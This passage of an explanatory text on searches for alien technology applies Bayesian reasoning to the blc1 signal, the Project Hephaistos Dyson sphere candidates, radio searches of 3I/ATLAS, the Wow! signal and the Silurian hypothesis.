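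Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, first checked whether the observations away from the star were sensitive enough to detect blc1. These observations were short and pointed at quasars, distant galaxies whose radio noise makes faint signals harder to see. Together these reduced the signal's expected strength relative to the noise about threefold. Since blc1 was on average 18 times stronger than the noise, it should still have been visible. The team added up all the data taken away from the star and found no trace of blc1, except a very faint signal in the last such observation that did not drift as blc1 did.

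The other reason to take blc1 seriously was its drift. Its frequency rose by about 0.03 hertz every second, and the rate changed smoothly, as it would if the transmitter were on a spinning or orbiting body. Motion would have to involve an acceleration of about a centimetre per second per second to cause this drift. A car or an aircraft fast enough to cause it would soon have left the area. The drifts of the satellites above the horizon changed too quickly, and no deep-space probe fitted either. A transmitter at Proxima whose operators had corrected for their own motion would show only the drift due to the Earth's movement, which blc1 did not match. A transmitter on one of Proxima's planets could have shown a drift of about the right size, but so could slowly warming electronics.

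Re-observation, which earlier searches had mostly relied on, found nothing. The team observed Proxima again on three days in November 2020, and for 12 hours a day from 29 April to 3 May 2021, on the same dates and schedule as in 2019. This is limited evidence against a transmitter, which might not run all the time. Its frequency could also have moved outside the range the team reports on, which is within 2 kilohertz of the original. The known planet in Proxima's habitable zone orbits every 11 days at about 47 kilometres per second, and by a rough calculation, that motion could shift the frequency of a transmitter there by up to 150 kilohertz either way.

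A search for similar signals settled whether blc1 was interference. If it was, the device responsible might have produced signals at other frequencies too, so Sheikh and colleagues searched the same observation for signals that drifted in proportion to blc1. They found 111, all of which the software had already rejected under the on-and-off test because they appeared when the telescope was pointing elsewhere. Thirty-six had the same shape as blc1 over the five hours, and another 27 had that shape in reverse, falling in frequency where blc1 rose.

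These lookalikes also revealed a mechanism. Digital devices keep time with oscillators that vibrate at standard frequencies. When two signals mix in a circuit, they produce new ones at the sums and differences of the original frequencies. Three lookalikes, near 712, 856 and 1,062 megahertz, differed in frequency from blc1 by whole multiples of 2.000004 megahertz, to within about 100 hertz. An unrelated signal would come that close to a multiple by chance only about once in 10,000 times. Three out of a few dozen did so, and the team had already found the same spacing in other groups of lookalikes.

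The team also searched some 7,000 archived observations from 2019 and 2020, plus the rest of the Proxima campaign, and found five fainter signals near 982 megahertz that resembled blc1. One appeared four days before blc1, when the telescope was observing something else, and at least three were clearly interference. The team checked four of the five and found the companion frequencies active at the same times.

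blc1 passed the on-and-off test because its strength happened to vary in step with the telescope's schedule. With 63 lookalikes that failed and one signal that passed, interference of this kind passed the test about once in 64 times. The Bayes factor from passing was therefore no more than about 64, which is very little against Siraj and Loeb's Copernican estimate of 1 in 100 million for a transmitter at that star system. The software also looks for exactly the signals that pass. It had billions of channels to choose from, so it was likely to find the rare piece of interference that behaved like a transmitter in space.

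Nobody has identified the device, but this weakens the conclusion only slightly, because the evidence for it is the family of related signals. Sheikh and colleagues turned their work into ten checks for later signals. Most use existing data, such as confirming that the instruments worked, looking for a weaker version of the signal off target, consulting lists of known transmitters, comparing the signal's drift with that of moving objects, and searching the archive and other frequencies for related signals. Observing the target again comes last unless it is easy to do. Unlike the general procedure for testing a claim, the list is specific to steady narrowband signals observed with a single dish.

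### Seven stars with too much infrared

The volunteers noticed Boyajian's Star because it looked odd, and people asked what an artificial cause would predict only afterwards. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) recommend looking for anomalies because such a search does not depend on a model of what aliens build. Astronomers in Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, instead calculated how a star with a Dyson sphere would look and then searched for matching stars.

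A partial Dyson sphere captures a fraction of its star's light, uses the energy and gives it off as heat. The star looks fainter by that fraction, and the structure adds infrared light whose spectrum depends on its temperature. One of the project's best fits has a structure at 178 kelvin (about −95 °C) that captures 16 per cent of the light of a small red star. By a rough calculation, the system would be 16 per cent fainter in visible light and at a wavelength of 3.4 micrometres, but about 12 times brighter at 12 micrometres and about 130 times brighter at 22 micrometres.

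*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) combined sky surveys from Gaia in visible light, 2MASS in the near infrared, and WISE at longer infrared wavelengths, then filtered the combined data in several steps.

| Filter | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light-years) and in all three surveys | about 5 million |
| Detected by WISE at both 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
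| Brightness fits one of 220,745 model stars with Dyson spheres | 11,243 |
| Not inside a nebula, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, unreliable distance or blurred shape | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both 12 and 22 micrometres | 368 |
| Inspection of the images by eye | 7 |

The filters could also discard real Dyson spheres. The search rejected stars that varied in brightness, because young stars often do. A swarm of very large structures would also make a star's brightness vary, so the filters might have rejected a star like Boyajian's.

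All seven remaining stars, labelled A to G, are M dwarfs, the smallest and coolest ordinary stars. In the last step, the team inspected 368 stars and found that 328, or 89 per cent, were blends, in which light from another object had leaked into the measurement. WISE has poor resolution, about 6.5 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22, so the light of any faint galaxy close to a star merges with the star's. The team could not see another object near the seven, but the high rate of blends should have been a warning that they might be blends too.

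Dust was the other possible natural cause, and the filters could do little to exclude it because Suazo and colleagues' model of a Dyson sphere is mathematically identical to that of a thin disc of dust around a star. Young stars have such discs, so Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, checked the ages of the seven candidates and three similar stars, H, I and J. They took spectra of five and looked for the red light that hydrogen emits as gas falls onto a young star. Four showed none, and the fifth showed a weak glow typical of an active older star. All ten have the size and surface gravity of mature M dwarfs. Old stars can have dusty discs after collisions between planets, but astronomers had found discs that bright only around larger stars, or around M dwarfs that showed signs of youth. These results made dust a poor explanation, but they were not enough to support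 a Dyson sphere.

### Galaxies behind the stars

Radio surveys gave the first sign of the real cause. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources within about 6 arcseconds of three of the seven candidates, A, B and G. At most about 0.5 per cent of M dwarfs emit steady radio waves that such surveys can detect, so three out of seven would be very surprising if the stars were responsible. Galaxies with a feeding black hole at the centre often emit such waves. One rare kind, hot dust-obscured galaxies, would also fit the infrared measurements, because their dust hides their visible light and glows at 12 and 22 micrometres.

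A radio source near a star does not prove that the infrared light comes from that source. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025) used networks of linked radio telescopes to make a much sharper image of the source near candidate G. The source is the core of an active galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star. The infrared light at 12 and 22 micrometres is centred near the galaxy, while the shorter wavelengths are centred on the star. They detected no radio waves from the star.

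Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison of positions for the other candidates in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*. They concluded that galaxies had contaminated B and C, found suggestive evidence of contamination for A, and saw no obvious sign of a contaminant at D, E or F. For D and E, the 12-micrometre light was centred a little over an arcsecond from the star. They measured ordinary M dwarfs in the same way and found that about nine in ten would show a displacement at least that large because the images are poor. A galaxy one arcsecond away could not have stood out, so the lack of a clear displacement was hardly evidence for a Dyson sphere.

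By then, the James Webb Space Telescope had observed D and E, in July and September 2025. Its resolution makes it much better at distinguishing the hypotheses. A structure as warm as the candidates' infrared light implied would have to be closer to such a star than the Earth is to the Sun. From more than 200 parsecs away, it would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, more than ten times too small for Webb to resolve, so all the excess infrared light should appear to come from a single point at the star.

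Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that another object about an arcsecond from each star supplied most of the light at the longer wavelengths. The star contributed only about 2 per cent of the light at 15 micrometres for D, and an estimated 10 per cent for E. The expansion of the universe had stretched the lines in the spectra by 92 per cent for D and 41 per cent for E, which places these background objects billions of light-years away. The object near D's star is probably a galaxy with a hidden black hole, and the one near E's star is forming stars rapidly. D's star, measured separately from the galaxy, is no brighter than an ordinary star should be.

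The result for E is slightly less direct, because a bright patch of the galaxy overlaps the star in the longer-wavelength images. The team measured the star separately only at 5.6 micrometres and inferred its brightness at longer wavelengths from a model. But the spectrum taken at the star's position shows the galaxy's features, with no remaining light that would need a structure to explain it.

Seven chance alignments are plausible, although the 2024 paper argued that seven was too many. It estimated that a suitable galaxy would lie within 3.25 arcseconds of a random star about 12 times in a million, which predicts two or three alignments among the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues pointed out that some of those stars were detected only because a galaxy had made them look bright enough. The right number to multiply by is closer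 to the original 5 million, which gives about 60.

Sixty is too high, because many of those galaxies would have been visible in ordinary images or would have spoiled the fit to the model. The estimate should include only galaxies that are bright in the infrared and almost invisible otherwise. The 5 million circles around the stars cover about 13 square degrees, so seven alignments require about one such galaxy for every two square degrees. Surveys of the brighter ones have found only about one per 31 square degrees. The candidates are mostly fainter than those, and galaxies become more numerous, perhaps tenfold for each magnitude fainter. That would nearly make up the shortfall, but nobody has yet counted the fainter galaxies. If all seven galaxies had to lie within one arcsecond of their stars, as those behind D and E do, the shortfall would be about ten times larger.

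| Candidate | What observers found | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A radio source about 1.3 arcseconds from the star | A background galaxy is likely |
| B | A radio source 2.6 arcseconds away, at the centre of the 12-micrometre light | Explained |
| C | A faint galaxy 3.5 arcseconds away, at the centre of the 12-micrometre light | Explained |
| D | A galaxy in Webb's images and spectra | Explained |
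| E | A galaxy in Webb's images and spectra | Explained |
| F | No other object near the star, in images too coarse to exclude one | Open |
| G | An active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away | Explained |

If the five explained cases are a fair guide, Laplace's rule gives a 6 in 7 chance that F is another background galaxy. Most of the remaining 1 in 7 goes to unusual dust and causes nobody has thought of, because a Dyson sphere has a far lower prior probability. Korn and colleagues calculate that Webb could detect the infrared light from F, so a similar observation could probably settle what F is.

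### What a positive result would have looked like

Each of these tests could have come out the other way. In most cases that would have helped the technological explanation without proving it.

| Case | Result that would have favoured technology | What could still have imitated it |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses of 1967 | An interval that varied over a planet's year, and no other sources like it | A neutron star orbiting another star, which astronomers first found in 1974 |
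| Boyajian's Star | Dips equally deep in every colour, with sharp shapes that recurred, and heat from the structures | Large dust grains, or big solid bodies such as planets |
| blc1 | A signal from Proxima at two distant observatories at once, with no lookalikes elsewhere | A spacecraft of ours in nearly the same direction |
| Hephaistos candidates | All the infrared light at the star's position, with a smooth spectrum | A disc of coarse dust, or a galaxy too close to the star for Webb to separate |

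The colour test could give much stronger evidence against solid objects than for them. Solid objects dim all colours equally and fine dust does not, so the 2017 dips, which were deeper in blue light, nearly eliminated solid objects as the main cause. But coarse dust also dims all colours equally. If one dusty star in five had dips of equal depth (an invented figure), finding them would have given a Bayes factor of only 5 for solid objects over dust, and some solid objects are natural. Webb's images could likewise give stronger evidence against a Dyson sphere than for one. An extra source beside the star was strong evidence against a sphere, whereas a single point would have been consistent with both a sphere and a dust disc.

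To go further, astronomers would have needed a prediction that held for a sphere but not for dust. Fine silicate dust has a broad spectral feature near 10 micrometres, so a smooth spectrum would have counted against fine dust, though not against coarse dust. A sphere must also take from the starlight the energy that it gives off as heat, so a star inside one should look dimmer than others of its type, by 8 to 16 per cent for most of these candidates. A background galaxy adds infrared light without dimming the star. However, the brightness of ordinary M dwarfs of the same colour varies by more than this expected dimming, so the check would work only for a sphere that captured much more of the light.

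Radio signals offer the best prospect of a clear positive, because natural explanations for them have already been ruled out. Our own spacecraft show what a genuine detection looks like. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Case for Technosignatures* that four planets in the Solar System had working radio transmitters at the time, counting Earth and the spacecraft active at Venus, Mars and Jupiter. Large radio telescopes still receive Voyager 1, which has left the region filled by the solar wind. Its signal is narrow in frequency and comes from one point in the sky. The frequency drifts exactly as the motions of the Earth and the spacecraft require, and every suitable telescope that points there can pick up the signal.

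A transmitter at Proxima Centauri should behave the same way, except that nobody would know its frequency or motion beforehand. Sheikh and colleagues suggest watching the star from Parkes and from the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa at once. Both can see it for about four and a half hours at a time, and their receivers share the band around 982 megahertz. A signal recorded by both telescopes could not be local interference, such as from electronics near Parkes. If its frequency also rose and fell over several weeks with the 11-day orbit of Proxima's planet, it could not come from one of our spacecraft, because none of them moves that way.

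## What a search that finds nothing rules out

Astronomers listened to Proxima Centauri again after blc1 and detected nothing. How much such a null result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was something to find. Call that probability s. If the thing exists, the search misses it with probability 1 − s. If it does not exist, the search is certain to find nothing, provided the searchers recognise any false alarms. The Bayes factor of a null result is therefore 1 − s, and

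new odds = old odds × (1 − s).

Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that Voyager 1 is still transmitting, odds of 99 to 1. A telescope that would pick up its signal 99 per cent of the time detects nothing, so the odds fall a hundredfold, to about even. Now suppose an enthusiast is just as sure that somebody else in the Galaxy is transmitting, and the same telescope spends an hour on one star and detects nothing. If that hour had a one in a million chance of picking up such a transmission, the odds fall only from 99 to 98.9999. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is strictly true only when the search had no chance of finding what it was looking for.

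Weak searches that find nothing add up if they are independent. If a hundred searches each had a 1 per cent chance of detecting a transmitter that exists, finding nothing in all of them multiplies the odds that it exists by 0.99^100, or about 0.37. But if half of all possible transmitters use frequencies that no available receiver covers, no number of searches with those receivers can cut the odds to less than half their original value.

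### Listening to 3I/ATLAS

Almost all astronomers thought 3I/ATLAS was a comet, but several teams searched it for radio signals. All our spacecraft communicate by narrowband radio, and a transmitter inside the Solar System would be far easier to detect than one at another star.

Radio astronomers state their limits as equivalent isotropic radiated power, or EIRP. This is the power a transmitter would need in order to look as bright as it does if it radiated equally in all directions:

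EIRP = 4πd² × φ,

where d is the distance and φ the power arriving per square metre. A 1-watt transmitter behind a dish that concentrates its beam a thousandfold has an EIRP of 1,000 watts for anyone in the beam, and much less than 1 watt for almost everyone else.

The Allen Telescope Array in California started observing the interstellar object 3I/ATLAS about 23 hours after astronomers announced it. In *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025) report 73,974,799 "hits", places in the data where software found a narrow signal. Discarding the frequencies with the most interference left about 11 million hits, and keeping only those whose frequency drifted at a rate the object's motion could produce left about 2 million. They then compared a beam on the object with a beam just beside it, which left 211 hits to inspect by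 eye. Only 11 were clearly stronger in the beam on the object, and all 211 turned out to be interference, including one that matched the frequency of the Iridium communication satellites.

Filters like these remove false alarms, but they also lower s. The discarded frequencies made up 16 per cent of the band. They included 1,420.4 megahertz, where hydrogen atoms emit and where many searchers have long expected a beacon. Later searches with other telescopes covered that frequency.

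*Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for radio signals on the day before the object came closest to Earth. The search found 471,198 hits, of which nine appeared only when the telescope pointed at the object, and all nine were interference. The faintest signal it could detect would have delivered about 10^-25 watts per square metre. The object was 1.8 times as far from Earth as the Sun is, and a sphere with that radius has an area of about 10^24 square metres. A transmitter on the object radiating equally in all directions would therefore have needed a power of only about 0.1 watts to be detectable. A mobile phone emits about 1 watt.

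FAST, a 500-metre dish in China, was the most sensitive telescope. Seven of its candidate signals, all from 5 January 2026, appeared only in the beam pointing at the object. Li, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST*, attribute them to clocks in the telescope's electronics, because sums of multiples of the clock frequencies come close to the observed frequencies. This is weak evidence, because they allowed up to 50 multiples and some sums would match by chance. Stronger evidence is that the signals drifted at the wrong rate for the comet. Two of the published frequencies, 1,066.6534 and 1,333.3168 megahertz, are also in a ratio of almost exactly 4 to 5, as multiples of a single clock frequency could be.

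| Telescope | Dates | Time on the object | Frequencies (gigahertz) | Weakest detectable transmitter (EIRP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Telescope Array | 3 to 10 July 2025 | 7.25 hours in all | 1 to 9, less the discarded 16 per cent | 10 to 110 watts, depending on frequency and drift |
| Green Bank | 18 December 2025 | 15 minutes per receiver | 1.1 to 11.7, with a gap from 2.7 to 4.0 | 0.1 watts |
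| FAST | 3 and 29 October, 19 December 2025, 5 January 2026 | 1 hour per date | 1.05 to 1.45 | 0.003 watts on the best date |

These searches exclude a narrowband transmitter that was on at those times, at a frequency the telescopes covered, and bright enough in our direction to detect. A rough calculation, which ignores interference at the remaining frequencies, gives the chance that at least one of the three telescopes would have detected a steady transmitter whose frequency was equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 12 gigahertz. The chance is about 93 per cent if the transmitter's EIRP was over 110 watts, about 85 per cent at 1 watt, and about 4 per cent at 0.01 watts. Finding nothing therefore divides the odds that 3I/ATLAS carried a steady 200-watt transmitter in that range by about 14.

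The search barely weakens the broader claim that 3I/ATLAS is artificial. A probe might be switched off, long dead, aiming its beam elsewhere or using a laser. Sheikh and colleagues point out that the Voyagers will also be silent in the far future. If one artificial object in ten (an invented figure) carried a steady transmitter of over 110 watts in the range searched, the search would have had about a 9 per cent chance of detecting an artificial object (s). Someone who began with a 35 per cent chance that the object was not fully natural, the middle of Loeb's 30 to 40 per cent range, would come down to about 33 per cent. The comet's gas and dust are much better evidence that it is natural.

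Li and colleagues tried to use the lack of a signal to set an upper limit on the probability that an object like this has a transmitter. For each observation, they multiplied the chance of detecting a transmitter of a given power by the share of frequencies covered, and subtracted the result from 1. They then multiplied these values together. This treats repeated observations as independent, as if the transmitter picked a new frequency each time. But FAST covers only 4 per cent of the frequency range they assumed, and if a transmitter never changes frequency, listening to the same 4 per cent on four dates rules out little more than listening once.

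The upper limit that Li and colleagues calculate also depends mostly on the prior. One reasonable prior gives a limit of about 1 in 28,000, and another gives 1 in 230. Both priors assume that the probability cannot exceed 1 in 200, so the observations contributed almost nothing to the looser limit. They rightly present these figures as illustrations.

The observations were still worth making. Sheikh told Scientific American that studying natural objects prepares astronomers for ones that might not be natural (Mogensen 2026, *Search for alien technology on Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*).

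### A signal that came once

Astronomers can no longer repeat the searches of 3I/ATLAS at close range, but they can listen to a point in the sky for as long as they like. They have done this for the part of the sky that produced the Wow! signal, which the Big Ear telescope in Ohio recorded on 15 August 1977. The signal was 30 times stronger than the noise and fitted within one 10-kilohertz channel near the hydrogen frequency. Jerry Ehman, a volunteer, wrote "Wow!" beside it on the printout.

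The Big Ear telescope stood still while the Earth's rotation carried the sky past it, so a distant source would brighten and fade over 72 seconds as it crossed a beam. The Wow! signal did that. But the telescope had two beams, which the same point in the sky crossed about three minutes apart. Only one of them picked up the signal, so the source must have switched on or off between the two crossings.

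Big Ear looked for the Wow signal about a hundred more times and never found it again, but each visit lasted only 72 seconds per beam. Kipping and Gray (2022), in *Could the "Wow" signal have originated from a stochastic repeating beacon?*, count 90 usable visits between 1977 and 1984, a total of 3.6 hours of listening in almost seven years. Later searches lasted much longer. For example, the Hobart telescope in Tasmania tracked the position for 14 hours on each of six days.

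These searches rule out a steady source, and largely rule out one that repeats regularly with a period of less than 40 hours. Kipping and Gray simulated sources that transmit at random moments, with different average rates and durations, and counted how often Big Ear would have detected exactly one signal, in one beam only. For the best combination of rate and duration, this happened 32.3 per cent of the time. That is a good fit, because the chance of a random event occurring exactly once is never more than 37 per cent, whatever its average rate.

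Kipping and Gray then added 192 hours of later observations that detected nothing. At an average rate of λ signals a day, the chance of hearing none in a total time t is e^(−λt). A source that transmits often enough for Big Ear to have caught it once would probably have transmitted again while the later telescopes listened, so the best fit fell by a factor of about 18, to 1.78 per cent. They estimate that another 62 days of silence would push the hypothesis past three standard deviations, a common threshold in astronomy for taking a result seriously.

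Listening longer to the same spot can't count against a source that transmitted only once, since s is 0 for anything that has already stopped. Vidal and colleagues note that humans sent such a signal in 1974, a brief, powerful message from Arecibo. But the one-off hypothesis may be testable by watching the rest of the sky. Big Ear's two beams covered less than one part in 100,000 of the sky at any moment. If such signals last a few minutes and come from all directions, catching one in seven years suggests that roughly 100,000 others went undetected, or dozens a day. A receiver as sensitive as Big Ear that watched the whole sky near this frequency could test that within weeks.

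One-time interference would also fit the failure to detect the signal again. Ehman said in 1994 that Big Ear should have detected it again, and suspected a transmission from Earth reflected off space debris. Méndez, Ortiz Ceballos and colleagues argue against this in *Arecibo Wow! II* (2025), because anything in a low orbit would cross the beam in a fraction of a second, and no Ohio television station was using a frequency with harmonics near the signal. They also give each of six successive readings a 1 in 32 chance of having the right strength, and multiply these to estimate that random interference would imitate the 72-second pattern about once in a billion times. This overstates the case against interference, because readings 12 seconds apart are not independent. A source on the ground that slowly grew stronger and then weaker could match the pattern far more often.

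The most developed natural explanation of the Wow! signal is a cloud of cold hydrogen. The Arecibo telescope recorded similar but much weaker narrowband signals from small, cold hydrogen clouds. *Arecibo Wow! I* (2024) proposed that a burst of radiation, perhaps from a magnetar (a highly magnetised neutron star), made such a cloud flare up for a minute or so by amplifying its radio emission, much as a laser amplifies light. Nobody has seen a hydrogen cloud do this, except possibly in the Wow! signal itself.

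The 2025 paper revised the measurements that any explanation of the Wow! signal has to fit. Volunteers had photographed more than 75,000 pages of Big Ear's printouts, and in them Méndez and colleagues found two weaker signals from January 1978 that match known hydrogen clouds. The clouds' speeds came out wrong until the team realised that the receiver's channels ran in the opposite order from what earlier analysts had assumed. Correcting the order moves the Wow! signal's frequency from 1,420.456 to 1,420.726 megahertz. The signal was also stronger than most people had thought, at over 250 janskys (the usual unit of radio brightness) instead of 54, and its estimated position changes slightly.

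If hydrogen produced the signal, the new frequency means that the source was moving towards the Sun at 84 kilometres per second. Most hydrogen in the Galaxy's disc moves much more slowly relative to us, but some clouds above and below the disc are that fast. The new frequency is therefore compatible with the cloud explanation but adds little support for it. The explanation now predicts that a small cold cloud with that speed should still be at one of two possible positions, one for each beam. The revision also means that searches aimed at the old frequency or position had a lower s than the observers believed. Méndez and colleagues call the cloud explanation plausible but leave the question open, and *The Ohio SETI Program* (Méndez, Dixon and Childers, 2026) still describes the signal's origin as unknown.

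### How much of the haystack

Sixty years of radio searches have found no signal. People sometimes treat this as evidence that nobody is transmitting, but *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection* (2023) observes that it is also consistent with a search that has barely begun. Astronomers have tried to measure the search's progress by treating it as a hunt for needles in a "cosmic haystack".

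*How Much SETI Has Been Done?* (Wright, Kanodia and Lubar, 2018) estimates how much of the range of possible radio signals has been searched. This range has eight dimensions: three for position in space, and one each for power, frequency, bandwidth, repetition rate and polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves). Wright and colleagues had to choose its boundaries. They included transmitters within about 33,000 light-years that have an effective isotropic radiated power (EIRP) above 10 trillion watts, roughly that of Arecibo's radar, and send signals between 10 megahertz and 115 gigahertz that repeat at least once a year. The searches they counted had covered 6 parts in 10^18 of this range, which is like searching 8,000 litres of the Earth's oceans.

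An earlier estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues was about a glass of water. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives their range as 5 parts in 10^26 to 1.5 parts in 10^18, depending on whether transmitters last 100 years or 3 billion. Using Wright and colleagues' measure, *SETI in the Spatio-Temporal Survey Domain* (2019) found that optical telescope surveys cover 10 to 100 times more than typical radio searches, but still a tiny fraction.

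None of these fractions is s. A fraction would equal s if there were exactly one transmitter, equally likely to be anywhere in the haystack. The fractions also depend on where the haystack's boundaries are set. Breakthrough Listen's first large survey watched each of 692 stars for five minutes. Since the haystack includes signals that repeat only once a year, five minutes covers about a hundred-thousandth of the time dimension. For transmitters that are always on, five minutes is enough. If we count only those, and only signals a few hertz wide, the survey's share of the haystack grows by a factor of about 100 million by a rough calculation, to around 5 parts in 100 billion.

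Stating which transmitters a search would have found is more informative. The Breakthrough Listen survey excludes continuous narrowband transmitters between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz with power above about 5 trillion watts at those 692 stars. It could not exclude even a network of 1-megawatt transmitters that broadcast in all directions, spaced less than a light-year apart throughout our neighbourhood.

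The limits weaken quickly with distance, because the power a transmitter needs to be detected grows with the square of the distance. FAST could have detected 0.003 watts from 3I/ATLAS, but *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-hosting Systems* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that its limit for seven nearby stars is about 400 million watts. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes a 30-second search of the whole visible sky at once, which would have found a transmitter of 10^14 watts at 33 light-years, or one of 10^18 watts at 3,300 light-years.

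Searches for something new normally begin with weak limits like these, which exclude only the most extreme possibilities. One such search examined 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. An early attempt to detect neutrinos from the Sun set a limit far above the expected number, and a reviewer compared it to standing on a mountain, reaching for the moon and concluding that it was more than eight feet away. Wright and colleagues reply that prehistoric people probably did just that and learned something.

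### How many empty targets are enough

Even with a perfect instrument, strong evidence of absence takes more than a few targets. Kipping, who calculated that strong evidence of life would require 12,366 positive results out of 12,366, also worked out the case in which every target tests negative. If life produces the signature on a fraction f of targets and confounders imitate it on a fraction c, the chance that all N targets test negative is (1 − f)^N × (1 − c)^N. Without life it is (1 − c)^N. The unknown rate of confounders doesn't matter here because its term cancels in the ratio of the two.

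That leaves the average of (1 − f)^N over the possible values of f. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 1/(N + 1), so the Bayes factor in favour of absence is N + 1. It reaches 10, Kipping's threshold for strong evidence, at 9 targets. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to values of f near 0 and near 1. Its Bayes factor is about √(πN), so reaching 10 takes 32 targets. A prior that Kipping designed to make every number of positives equally likely gives √(N + 1), so reaching 10 takes 99 targets. For the 25 planets that the Habitable Worlds Observatory may study, the three priors give Bayes factors of 26, 9 and 5.

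Real instruments miss some signatures. If each search has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a signature that is there, the number of targets needed rises from 9 to about 99, and at 1 per cent it rises to about 1,000. Someone who expects only one star in a million to have a transmitter would have to search about 2.3 million stars perfectly and find nothing before the odds fell tenfold.

Breakthrough Listen surveyed 692 stars, far more than 32. For continuous transmitters above 5 trillion watts in its band, the survey comes close to Kipping's ideal. If every possible fraction of stars with such a transmitter is equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor against the claim that some unknown fraction has one is 693. But Earth would not have counted as having one, because Arecibo's radar, though powerful enough, ran only part of the time and lit up only a small patch of sky.

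## Whether a claim can gain or lose support without a direct test

Astronomers can survey the same stars again with a better radio receiver, but some claims cannot be tested directly. Nobody can visit the Earth of 56 million years ago, wait a trillion years for the universe to cool, or build an accelerator powerful enough to test string theory directly. People still argue for and against such claims, and some of the arguments are good.

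### An industry in the rocks

Complex life has lived on land for some 400 million years, and our industrial civilisation is about 300 years old, so another species could have built an industry and vanished long before us. Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, asked whether geologists could detect such a civilisation. The name comes from the buried reptiles in an old *Doctor Who* episode. They define an industrial civilisation as one that harnesses external energy sources on a global scale.

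Ruins and fossils would be little help in detecting a civilisation that existed millions of years ago. The oldest large land surface still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old, and the ocean floor holds no sediment older than about 170 million years. Cities cover less than 1 per cent of the Earth, and geologists have dug or drilled only a tiny fraction of its ancient surfaces. They have a few thousand nearly complete skeletons from the whole age of the dinosaurs, a handful for every 100,000 years, so a species as short-lived as ours could easily be missing. The chance of finding objects or bodies from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old is small, so the lack of fossil cities is very weak evidence against its existence.

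Schmidt and Frank turned instead to chemical traces, which spread around the world. Ocean mud builds up by at most a few centimetres per thousand years, so our industrial age will probably leave a layer a few centimetres thick.

| What our layer will contain | What else produces it |
|---|---|
| Less carbon-13, because fossil fuels come from living things, which contain little of it | Any large release of carbon from buried organic matter or methane |
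| Signs of warming, acid oceans, faster erosion and seabeds without oxygen | Any strong, sudden warming |
| More chromium and other metals | Several ancient warming events |
| Extinctions, and the sudden spread of animals such as rats | Several ancient warming events |
| Plastics and synthetic chemicals | Nothing known in nature, but nobody knows how long they last in mud |
| Plutonium-244, after a large nuclear war | Exploding stars, which supply the Earth with very little |

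The closest natural match to the changes humans are causing is a warming event 56 million years ago. A large amount of carbon entered the air and oceans, perhaps in less than 5,000 years, and temperatures rose by 5 to 7 °C. Between 30 and 50 per cent of one major group of seabed organisms died out, mammals spread across North America, and several metals became more abundant. Almost all the changes geologists have found from this event go in the same direction as ours and are of similar size. The carbon may have come from magma that pushed into sediments rich in organic matter. Smaller events of the same kind followed over the next 6 million years, and in the Jurassic and Cretaceous large parts of the ocean repeatedly lost their oxygen.

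A drop in carbon-13 followed by warming is about as probable after industrial activity as after a magma intrusion that releases carbon, so the Bayes factor between the two explanations is close to 1. The speed of the release might separate them, because we seem to be releasing carbon much faster than such intrusions did. But the methods for dating old sediments can't reliably distinguish a few centuries from a few thousand years.

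Synthetic molecules would be much better evidence of an earlier industry. For example, living things build their amino acids in only one of two mirror-image forms, while most industrial processes make both. A worldwide layer of plutonium-244 would also be very hard to explain without a nuclear war. Plutonium-244 has a half-life of 80.8 million years, so 62 per cent of any that fell 56 million years ago would remain, and 3 per cent of any that fell 400 million years ago. Finding no such layer would be much weaker evidence against an earlier industry. If one industrial species in ten fought a large nuclear war (an invented figure), even a perfect search that found no plutonium would lower the odds of an earlier industry by only a tenth.

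Plastics and plutonium are distinctive traces, but another species might never have made them. It is more likely to have burned fossil fuel, though natural events can leave similar traces.

The carbon marker is more useful for ruling things out. The event 56 million years ago lasted 100,000 to 200,000 years, far longer than the release of carbon that seems to have started it. A fossil-fuel industry much bigger than ours has been should leave a similarly long disturbance. If the record for a period is continuous and shows no drop in carbon-13, there was probably no such industry then. This would not rule out a species that got its energy from sunlight and rivers. Schmidt and Frank point out that a civilisation has to become more sustainable to last, which makes its traces fainter.

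Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt their own hypothesis that an industrial civilisation existed on Earth before ours. Many of the ancient climate events that might be traces of one coincide with volcanic activity or movements of the Earth's crust, which can release carbon, and anyone could fit an imagined civilisation to almost any rock. They write that the hypothesis should not be considered likely "merely because no other valid idea presents itself". They propose finding out how long plastics and synthetic chemicals survive in ocean mud, then checking sediments from the ancient events for odd compositions. They would ask which fossil species might have been responsible only if something turned up. Vidal and colleagues add that geologists could look for structures left by large mining operations.

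### A reason to stay asleep

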